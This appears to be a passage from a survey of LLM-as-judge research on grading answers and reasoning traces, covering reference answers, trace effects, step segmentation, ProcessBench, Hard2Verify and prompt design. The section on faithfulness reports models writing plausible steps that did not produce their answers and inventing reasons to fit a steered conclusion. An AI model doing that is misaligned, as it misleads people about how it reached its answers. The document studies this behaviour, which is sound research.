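In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own knowledge limits its grading when it has no reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models then judged the same answers. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives some of the kappa values for agreement between judges and experts when the judges graded one answer at a time.

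| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The judges were of little use on questions they had got wrong themselves, unless they had an expert's reference. GPT-4o's own answer didn't help it on these questions because that answer was wrong. Comparing rows is risky because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which may differ between rows. Still, the gain from an expert's reference is large in most rows. With that reference, the small Qwen model did better than GPT-4o did without one.

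The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to make it wrong. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

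Without a reference answer, judges also tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports this from tests in three languages.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the link between solving and judging on a larger scale. Fifteen models attempted about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all fifteen, with the reasoning traces visible but no reference answer. Overall, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, and the relationship was nearly linear.

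The link was strongest on medium-difficulty problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were hardly better judges. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The judges' written reasoning helps explain this. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were grading. On harder problems their own solutions were more often wrong, so they rejected correct answers that didn't match. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

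Wrong solutions were harder to catch when they came from stronger models. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The judges in this study are now dated. More of these problems will be easy for newer judges, but the models they grade have improved too.

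*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, gives a more hopeful result. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and their verdicts matched human verdicts on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. A judge that approved every step would match the human verdicts only on the correct steps, so these judges did better than blanket approval. That is a low bar, but it suggests that a judge can catch some errors in work it could not have done correctly itself.

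There may be no better model available to judge a newly released one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting for the judge's bias, including estimators such as PPI++, can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Showing the judge the trace

The trace might help a judge grade answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with ten judges and 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions covers single facts, while HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 of competition mathematics. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, and another model checked them against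 the datasets' answer keys.

The judges received each answer either alone or with its trace, and never with a reference answer. Without reasoning first, they had to output "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Fails therefore include answers that the judge was merely unsure about.

The paper reports a figure called overconfidence, which it defines as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge passes. The published numbers are actually shares of all answers, as the pass rate shows:

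pass rate = share correct − correct answers rejected + wrong answers passed

For Qwen3-8B judging its own answers on Natural Questions without the traces, this is 23.2 − 3.6 + 38.2 = 57.8%. The overconfidence figure of 38.2% is a share of all answers, and 76.8% of all answers were wrong, so the judge passed about half of the wrong ones. The table converts the published Natural Questions figures in the same way. Each cell gives the result for the answer alone, then with the trace.

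| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

With the reasoning traces in view, Qwen3-8B's pass rate as a judge rose from 57.8% to 88.0%. Pass rates also rose for the six other judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak. One trace, about who appears in a Green Day video, starts from the wrong album and builds a plausible story on it.

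Despite its apparent success, Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers when the traces were in view. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its agreement just by becoming stricter. Claude's kappa rose only from 0.48 to 0.52, and its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) fell from 0.62 to 0.48. There is stronger evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 used the traces well, since its J rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

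On GSM8K, leniency raised agreement instead, because 94% of the answers were correct. With the traces in view, Qwen3-8B passed almost everything, and its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Of the 30 wrong answers, it passed 12 without the traces and 26 with them. On a set of 140 MATH-500 answers, half of them wrong, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, but agreement rose from 52.9% to 63.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weak judges. So whether a judge is weak or strong doesn't fully predict whether it will benefit from seeing the traces.

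Stronger models' traces misled even the best judges. All six judges tested graded DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions much less accurately when they could see the traces. Claude's agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o passed 17% of the wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible even when the answer is wrong, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong models' errors.

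Whether the judge had written the trace itself made little difference to the pass rate. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge and read them with their traces.

The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which probably limited their performance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the newest of the ten judges, was shown only the answers to GSM8K problems, it did not confirm about a third of the correct ones, though it can easily do the arithmetic. A judge that could work through the problem first would depend less on the reasoning trace.

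A trace is also poor independent evidence, because it comes from the same model as the answer and often contains the same mistake. Source documents don't have this weakness. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check whether documents supported claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 when they were given only the claims, and 0.78 to 0.80 when they were also given the documents. Access to the documents mattered far more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

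### What in the trace sways the verdict

Tu and colleagues also altered traces to see what influenced the judges. They added four true but irrelevant statements to Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days". They then made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the share of answers that each judge passed.

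| Judge | Original trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Most of the judges passed far fewer answers when the trace opened with irrelevant facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1%, so the irrelevant facts must have led it to reject nearly all the correct answers. Such facts usually lowered the pass rate less when they came at the end of the trace.

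The true statements disrupt the relevance and coherence of the trace. Tu and colleagues describe them as a test of fluency, but each statement is fluent in itself. False statements often lowered the pass rate further, but not steadily. GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 7.8% as the researchers introduced more errors, then rose to 23.4% in the version labelled as entirely wrong. That version, as printed in the paper's appendix, contains fewer false claims than the one before it, so we can't tell from this series how much the number of errors matters.

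### When to hide the trace

A judge can reasonably mark down a trace for irrelevant material when it is grading the trace, but doing so is a mistake when it is grading only the answer. Tu and colleagues similarly argue that a judge that rejects a correct answer because of a flawed reasoning step has given the wrong verdict on the answer.

With a reliable reference, a judge grading correctness needs only the question, the extracted answer and the reference, so there is little reason to show it the whole trace. Some answers need context, such as "x = 4" when the trace defines x as a number of dozens, but including the definition with the answer should be enough.

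Without a reference answer, hiding the trace from a weak judge is safer. A strong judge may benefit from seeing the trace, but this needs testing on labelled answers from the model it will grade, because Claude's agreement improved with Qwen3-8B's traces and fell sharply with DeepSeek's. The test should count wrong answers passed and correct answers rejected separately. Experts' time may be better spent checking model-written references, which did almost as well as expert-written ones in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

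Hiding the trace brings back the problems of grading only the final answer, such as giving the pen trace full marks. The judge also loses any useful evidence in the trace. Seeing such evidence helped DeepSeek-V3.1 cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 45% to 23%. If the question is whether the hospital should disclose its error, the final answer is only "yes" or "no", and almost everything worth grading is in the reasoning.

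A grader who needs to assess both the answer and the reasoning can use one judge to mark the answer without the trace and another to mark the steps, with the final answer hidden if necessary. This stops a persuasive trace from influencing the mark for the answer, but the judge of the steps still has to understand the subject. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't judge whether an answer is right is unlikely to reliably judge the reasoning behind it, since checking several linked steps is usually harder than checking one result.

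## Grading the steps for validity, relevance and coherence

Grading the steps of a trace requires a definition of a good step, and researchers use many different definitions. Some may call a fault a hallucination, while others call the same fault a lack of faithfulness. Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the overlapping terms into four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility.

### Four ways a step can fail

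A grounded step agrees with the question and any accompanying documents. A valid step contains no error, so its arithmetic is right and it follows from the earlier steps, or at least doesn't contradict them. A coherent step relies only on things the reader has already been told. A step has utility if it helps reach the correct answer.

If the earlier question about Ann, who pays $20 for 4 pens at $3 each, also mentioned that the shop closes at six, each of these traces would fail only one criterion.

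| Criterion | Trace | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The pens cost $2 each. 4 × 2 = 8. 20 − 8 = 12. | The question gives the price as $3. |
| Validity | 4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 6. | 4 × 3 is 12. |
| Coherence | 20 − 12 = 8. | Nothing explains the 12. |
| Relevance | The shop closes at six. 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. | The closing time has no bearing on the change. |

Checking the final answer would catch the wrong price and the wrong product, because both lead to wrong answers. It would miss the unexplained 12 and the remark about closing time. If the question didn't mention opening hours, that remark would be ungrounded as well as irrelevant.

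The table lists relevance instead of utility because the two differ slightly. Lee and Hockenmaier connect utility with informativeness, which a step has if it adds something new that helps derive the answer. Redundant or off-topic steps lack it. This is close to logical relevance. But many researchers measure utility as the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given step, which they can estimate by having a model finish the solution many times. The step 4 × 3 = 14 scores low on that measure because it makes a correct answer less likely, but it is still relevant because Ann's change depends on the cost of the pens. A prompt that asks a judge whether a step "helps" doesn't specify which of these to grade.

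Whether a step is ungrounded or invalid depends on where the fact it contradicts appears. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that puts Einstein's death in 1965. If the question states that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid.

### Cutting a trace into steps

Blank lines usually separate steps, but they are a poor guide to the structure of an argument. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that some solutions had so many blank lines that single steps made no sense alone, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped those whose final answer changed.

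In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) distrust using a model to split long traces, because it may divide the same text differently on each run and may also rewrite it. They split only at a blank line that follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which keeps more code and multi-line algebra in one piece. Under this rule, traces from the open model Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026 competition problems had about 154 steps each.

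The marks depend on how a trace is divided into steps. The trace 4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 8 has two steps, both wrong. If the model first restates the question in four short sentences and each counts as a step, two of the six steps are wrong. The share of sound steps rises from zero to two thirds, although the reasoning is no better. Error rates per step are therefore comparable only between traces divided by the same rule.

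A plain list of steps also misrepresents a trace in which the model backtracks. Suppose a model writes 4 × 3 = 14, then corrects it to 12 and completes the solution correctly. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics give the abandoned step low marks for validity and utility even though the model repaired it. *ReasoningLens* (2026) instead labels each part of the trace by its function, such as a reasoning step, an intermediate answer or a check, and links the parts to show where the model continues reasoning, checks or backtracks. These links let a grader distinguish an error that the model retracted from one that it relied on in later steps.

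### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In the simplest protocol, the judge gives one verdict on the whole trace. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses this protocol for proofs, which the judge must call correct or incorrect. A single verdict requires no segmentation and is enough for filtering out bad proofs, but it does not show a student or developer where the proof went wrong.

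In other studies, the judge looks only for the first error. Zheng and colleagues stop there because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. After the error 4 × 3 = 14, the step 20 − 14 = 6 is correct subtraction with a wrong number, and graders could reasonably mark it either way. But a judge that stops at the first error never records a second, independent one. In the original pen trace, where 20 − 14 became 8, it would report the multiplication error but not the subtraction error.

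The most detailed protocol has the judge mark every step, given the question and the steps before it. The instructions then need a rule for steps that rely on an earlier error. The step 20 − 14 = 6 passes if the judge checks whether it follows from the previous steps, but fails if the judge checks whether the result is true of Ann's purchase.

A grader also needs a rule for combining the step marks. If it averaged them, one fatal mistake among a hundred sound steps would barely lower the grade. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, avoids this by giving the whole trace the grade of its worst step. That is appropriate for a proof, but it is harsh on a trace whose worst step is a harmless digression.

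### ProcessBench and the 51.8% figure

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level, written by 12 open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution or recorded that it had none. Errors included wrong calculations, bad inferences, misused concepts and missing justifications. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed.

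Even these experts, who had reference solutions, found it hard to locate the first error. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five annotators gave the same verdict. Among the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the error-free solutions but only 47.8% of those with errors.

The figure of 51.8% for right answers with invalid traces on Omni-MATH comes from this work. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, 259 contained an error. The researchers deliberately chose 500 solutions with correct answers and 500 with incorrect ones, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common this combination is among all solutions. Among solutions with correct answers in the other datasets, the share containing an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 32.2% for OlympiadBench, another set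 of hard problems.

Counting a missing justification as an error makes the figure higher than a count of false statements would be. But discarding some solutions probably lowered it, since annotators found flawed solutions harder to agree on and a disproportionate number of them were likely discarded. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and current models presumably have a lower rate on the same problems.

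ProcessBench scores a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a judge that passes every solution gets zero. In 2024 the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was competitive with GPT-4o but behind o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Process reward models, trained specifically to score steps, mostly did worse than general models with a suitable prompt on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

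PRMBench (2025) divides step errors into nine classes, including contradictions between steps and missing premises, and has 150 annotated examples of each class. Researchers can therefore see which kinds of error a judge misses, which they cannot learn from a single score for finding the first error.

### Newer results on harder mathematics

*Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human annotation. It uses recent open-ended problems and solutions by frontier models, and a step must be both correct and adequately supported to pass. A process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

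Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026 as judges on its 200 solutions. Each solution has about nine steps, roughly four of which human annotators had marked as wrong. The judges listed the defects and the steps where they occurred. In one olympiad solution, a judge objected to the claim that every root of an equation except 1 must be smaller than 1 in absolute value, and gave a case in which −2 is a root. The judge called the defect fatal because the rest of the argument depended on the false claim.

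The scores are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of bad steps the judge flagged and the share of good steps it passed.

| Judge | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2, an open model | 69.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best single run | 69.3 |

Most single judges have margins of error of 3 to 7 points, so the ranking below GPT-5.4 is uncertain. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

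Claude Opus's main weakness was missing errors. It flagged 62.5% of the bad steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were bad. Given the number of bad steps, these figures imply that it passed about 90% of the good ones. Someone using it to check a proof could usually trust an objection, but could rely much less on the absence of one.

The small open model gained 13 points from discussion among three copies of itself because different runs miss different errors. The three copies cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark, against $79.13 for Opus. Much of the benefit comes from pooling the objections. Requiring a majority to flag the same step caught only 38% to 63% of the bad steps across all the panels that Wang and colleagues tried, because the judges often located errors in different places. The annotators of ProcessBench also disagreed about where errors were.

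Scores were lower on DeltaBench, a collection of long traces from science, coding and general reasoning. Opus scored 58.4 and the three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5. So a judge that works well on competition proofs may be much less dependable on other material.

These scores depend only on which steps the judge flags, so a judge that flags the right step for the wrong reason still gets full credit. One experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence about the reasons. A jury of models flagged 877 of 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026 problems, and Nemotron then retried those problems with its old trace in view. It got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when also given the diagnosis and severity of each fault. The diagnoses evidently contained useful information, though some could still have been wrong.

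The same jury flagged a defect in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, or about a third. Nobody checked those 505 traces by hand, so they are an unsorted mixture of right answers reached by luck, harmless flaws and false alarms.

### Removing the answer before grading the steps

A judge may read the steps leniently if it treats the answer as right, and look for faults if it treats the answer as wrong. The mark for the steps would then partly depend on the mark for the answer, which would distort any estimate of how often good reasoning leads to good answers.

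Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, deal with this by deleting the final-answer line from each trace. The benchmark's 1,500 questions are about images that contain text, such as receipts, charts and forms. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the image, the question, a set of reference steps and the shortened trace, but not the correct answer or the mark for the model's answer. It answers yes or no to four questions: whether the trace reasons in the required direction (for example, from a rule to a result, or from a result to a missing premise), whether its main claims are based on the image or the question, whether it includes the necessary steps, and whether it avoids inventing rules or values.

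On a sample of 300 traces, the judge's marks agreed with the majority verdict of three doctoral students with a kappa of 0.873. The students agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.860, though the two figures are not directly comparable. When the researchers reran the judge, 3.1% of its yes-or-no marks changed.

All 18 models scored higher for their reasoning than for their answers, by 8.8 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that it is easier to produce a trace that meets the criteria than a correct answer. But the scoring exaggerates the difference, because a trace with one fault can still earn three marks out of four, while a wrong answer earns none. Also, none of the four questions directly covers whether the calculations are right. If a trace for Ann's purchase reads 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 9, its answer gets zero, but its reasoning might get three marks or even four.

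Deleting the last line doesn't fully hide the answer. If a trace ends with 20 − 12 = 8 and then states that the answer is 8, the judge still sees the 8 in the subtraction. Deleting the 8 there too would leave an unfinished calculation to grade. The reference steps may also reveal the correct result. The method works best on traces whose conclusion is separate from the argument, as when several paragraphs about a hospital's duties end in a recommendation to disclose the error.

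### What a reader needs to be told

Coherence is harder to define than validity because it depends on the reader. Suppose a trace about four $3 pens includes the valid step 20 − 12 = 8 without showing where the 12 came from. An adult will work it out, but a child learning multiplication might not, and a teacher might deduct a mark because the exercise was about showing the working.

Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence inherently subjective for this reason. In their example, a step in a set of science explanations states that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of annotators marked the step as necessary, and another marked it as unnecessary. Both judgments are defensible, since the inference fails formally without the step but hardly any reader would notice its absence.

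Researchers often treat coherence as a kind of validity. ProcessBench counts missing conditions and justifications as errors, and Hard2Verify requires adequate support for each step, so a score on either benchmark mixes the ability to notice false statements and gaps. This makes sense for proofs, because a gap can hide a false claim, but less sense for everyday explanations, where leaving out the obvious helps the reader.

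Shuffling the steps of a good trace is one way to test a judge without deciding how much explanation is enough. If 20 − 12 = 8 comes before 4 × 3 = 12, both steps are still valid, but the 12 appears before it is explained. If a judge gives the shuffled trace the same coherence mark as the original, its mark does not reflect the order of the steps.

Passing this test is a modest achievement. A judge may notice a misplaced "therefore" without following the argument at all. Some shuffles are also harmless, since a trace that works out the cost of pens and the cost of notebooks can do so in either order. And incoherent traces in practice are more likely to have left something out than to have been scrambled. Deleting a step and asking the judge what is missing comes closer to that fault, but the tester then has to decide which steps a reader can do without, and annotators disagree about exactly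 that. (Order and completeness matter in a stricter way in instructions, where a missing step can make the task impossible.)

A rubric can reduce the disagreement between graders by specifying who the reader is. With a question such as "Could a first-year student follow this without working anything out on paper?", graders still have to use judgment, but they at least have the same reader in mind.

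### Agreement on each criterion

In *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), models answered financial questions by calling external tools for data, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the sequences of calls and the answers. Pairs of people graded 30 of these sequences on each of three criteria, using the same five-point scales. The judge and the people did not show the expected pattern of agreeing most on correctness and least on coherence.

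| Criterion | Agreement between two people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement of judge with people's average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the tool calls | 0.709 | 0.631 |
| Logical progression | 0.979 | 0.857 |
| Quality of the final answer | 0.567 | 0.720 |

Logical progression, the closest of these criteria to coherence, had the highest agreement in both columns. The order of tool calls is probably easier to judge than the order of ideas in prose, because a model can't calculate a ratio from figures it hasn't yet retrieved. The judge also had a reference sequence for comparison. Answer quality combined accuracy, completeness and clarity in a single mark, and Cao and colleagues attribute its low agreement to people weighing the three differently. With only 30 sequences per criterion, from three models of clearly different ability, the exact values could easily change in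 a larger study.

The human graders in the statistics study *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* fit the usual expectation better, agreeing most consistently about correctness and less about explanation and reasoning. The three judges, small models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not show this pattern. A fine-tuned Llama judge's rank correlation with the human average was 0.47 for correctness, 0.52 for explanation and 0.48 for reasoning. All three judges' scores differed most from the human marks on correctness. The paper suggests that such judges are too generous to wrong answers, which would produce a large error on that criterion.

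Agreement therefore seems to depend at least as much on how concretely the rubric defines a criterion as on the criterion's name, so one study's kappa for "coherence" is a poor guide to another's.

### Whether judges keep the criteria apart

The nearly equal correlations in the statistics study would also appear if each judge based all three scores on a single overall assessment. Two published examples are consistent with this. In one, a gambler starts with $50, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 0.25. A model set up the wrong states, used a method that doesn't apply and arrived at about 0.05. The DeepSeek judge, which was given the correct solution, scored this answer 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning alike. It gave a correct solution to another question 4.5 on all three.

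Identical marks across criteria can be correct, since a good solution is often good in every respect. But the human graders in this study gave the untuned Llama model an average of 2.5 for correctness and 3.6 for explanation, so they evidently saw many clear explanations of wrong answers.

Larger judges can separate criteria at least partly. Cao and colleagues used a separate prompt for each criterion, and their rankings changed with the criterion. GPT-5.4 came first of 13 models for the factual correctness of its answers but fourth for logical progression. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on good examples, its score for logical progression rose from 2.21 to 2.83, while its score for answer quality fell from 2.00 to 1.93, partly because the trained model often stopped before giving an answer. Its better-organised work did not raise the judge's mark for a missing answer. It is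 unclear whether the separate prompts or the stronger judge kept the criteria apart, since the two studies differ in both.

Lee and Hockenmaier asked whether a judge that is good at one criterion is also good at another. Across many models, skill at spotting contradictions was closely correlated with skill at spotting missing premises, so validity and coherence seem to draw on similar abilities. The link between groundedness and validity was weak. A small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models on validity. These results help in choosing a judge, but they don't show that its marks are independent, because a judge could be skilled at both criteria and still let a contradiction in a trace lower its mark for completeness.

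There is some evidence for a mechanism by which a model's impression of one quality could affect its mark for another. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) examined the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B while it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, and found a direction in those activations that closely tracked its decisions. On simple claims about the order of letters, positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with positions along a separately derived direction for truth. Pushing the activations along the first direction also changed the model's judgments of sentiment and fact. If a model's approval of a text is so closely connected to its judgment of whether the text is true, a well-written trace may well get a higher mark for validity than it deserves.

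That remains a conjecture about grading, because Lu and colleagues did not have the model mark any traces. The direction also accounted for only 26.3% of the variation in the activations they analysed, so much of the rest could reflect finer distinctions. Tu and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant facts are more relevant to grading, since adding those facts changed verdicts on unchanged answers.

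Finer distinctions appear to be harder for judges. In *GRACE*, all three judges agreed on whether a step was faithful to its source for 79.2% of steps, but on the category of error for only 62.1%. Some of this drop would occur with any graders, because more categories give more room for disagreement.

The four traces about Ann could serve as a more direct test. A judge that distinguishes the criteria should lower the groundedness mark for the $2 price, the validity mark for the product of 14, the coherence mark for the unexplained 12 and the relevance mark for the closing time, and leave the other marks roughly unchanged. If all four marks fall for every trace, reporting them separately gives a false impression of detail, and it would be more honest to report a single mark.

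### Sound steps that did not produce the answer

A trace can deserve full marks on all four criteria even if it didn't produce the answer. For example, a model that has memorized Ann's $8 from training could write 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8 only to match that answer.

Researchers usually call this a lack of faithfulness, but the word has several meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some papers use it to mean agreement with the question and earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, use it for steps that logically support the final answer. They found that some Llama models quickly learned to answer their training problems correctly with steps that didn't justify the answers. A judge can catch that fault from the text, but it can't detect when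 a model reached its answer first and then made up a good argument for it.

Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation. Li and colleagues similarly describe their process scores as a diagnosis of the visible trace, not as direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

Lu and colleagues showed how easily a model can fit its argument to a predetermined conclusion. When they pushed the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it often invented a reason to match, such as that "i" comes before "h". A judge would mark that reason as false. On controversial questions, where the model could choose its evidence, its arguments were better. Under the strongest push towards opposing a statement, 66.7% of them still counted as sound, compared with 36.7% under the strongest push towards supporting one. The researchers had chosen the direction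 of the conclusion in advance, but a judge could not have told this from reading a sound argument.

These interventions were artificial, so the percentages don't indicate how often models argue backwards in ordinary use. Finding that out requires experiments on the model that wrote the trace, such as having it answer without reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did, or changing the 12 in Ann's trace to 13 and seeing whether the model then answers $7.

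## How the judge is prompted and how it gives its score

The same judge can give the same trace different grades depending on how the prompt asks for the score. Someone building a judge has to decide whether it reasons before scoring, what it compares the trace with, how many criteria it scores at once, which scale it uses and how many times to run it. Extra reasoning and calls cost money, and several popular additions do little to improve agreement with human graders.

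### Reasoning before the score

A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score can't affect the score. If the prompt asks for the reasoning first, the model can check the steps before it gives a score.

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested five models on two sets of human-graded competition mathematics, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. When the judges could reason freely, their grades often became less consistent, with no significant change in performance. With structured reasoning, where the prompt sets out the stages, their grades often agreed better with human grades than when they scored without reasoning. This pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

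*RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses a prompt with such a structure. The judge analyses a student's steps against the rubric, identifies the correct and incorrect reasoning, and only then adds up the score. On the trace about Ann's pens, which contains 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8, the judge would have to record two errors before giving a mark. A judge reasoning freely could start from the correct final answer, $8, and look for reasons to agree. Even with the structured prompt, some of the judges' marks differed from human marks by two points or more. The causes included how severely errors were punished and whether the judge recognised a valuable insight.

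Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, derived the stages from human ratings that came without explanations. A reasoning model rated each text several times, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that reached the same rating as the human. Another model then summarised that reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a more detailed rubric, which raised agreement with humans and among different judges. The filter is imperfect because a model can reach a person's rating for different reasons, just as a trace can reach the right answer by luck.

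A higher reasoning setting does not always improve a judge's agreement with humans. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. But the setting made a large difference for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

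### Comparing with a reference solution

The most reliable strategy in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was a single call instructing the judge to compare the student's solution explicitly with a reference solution. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models and came first on three. It did better than three elaborate procedures, G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification (the judge drafts a verdict, generates questions to check it, and revises) and debate (several model instances argue about the grade).

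A likely reason is that a reference gives the judge information it may lack, as in Krumdick and colleagues' tests, while the other procedures mostly rework information it already has. Grayzel's results fit this explanation. With a reference solution, the best cheap judges agreed with human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The cheap judges in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* had no reference, and they trailed the strongest models by about 10% in accuracy.

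IMO-GradingBench comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), where the judges saw only the problem and the proposed proof. They did much worse than the paper's automatic grader, which worked on a related benchmark and was given reference solutions and grading guidelines. Part of the difference arises because the paper tested the automatic grader on totals over 30 problems, where errors on individual problems partly cancel out.

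A judge given a reference solution may mark down a correct solution that uses a different method, such as subtracting $3 from Ann's $20 four times. The grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) therefore states twice, partly in capitals, that the student's answer doesn't have to match the sample solution.

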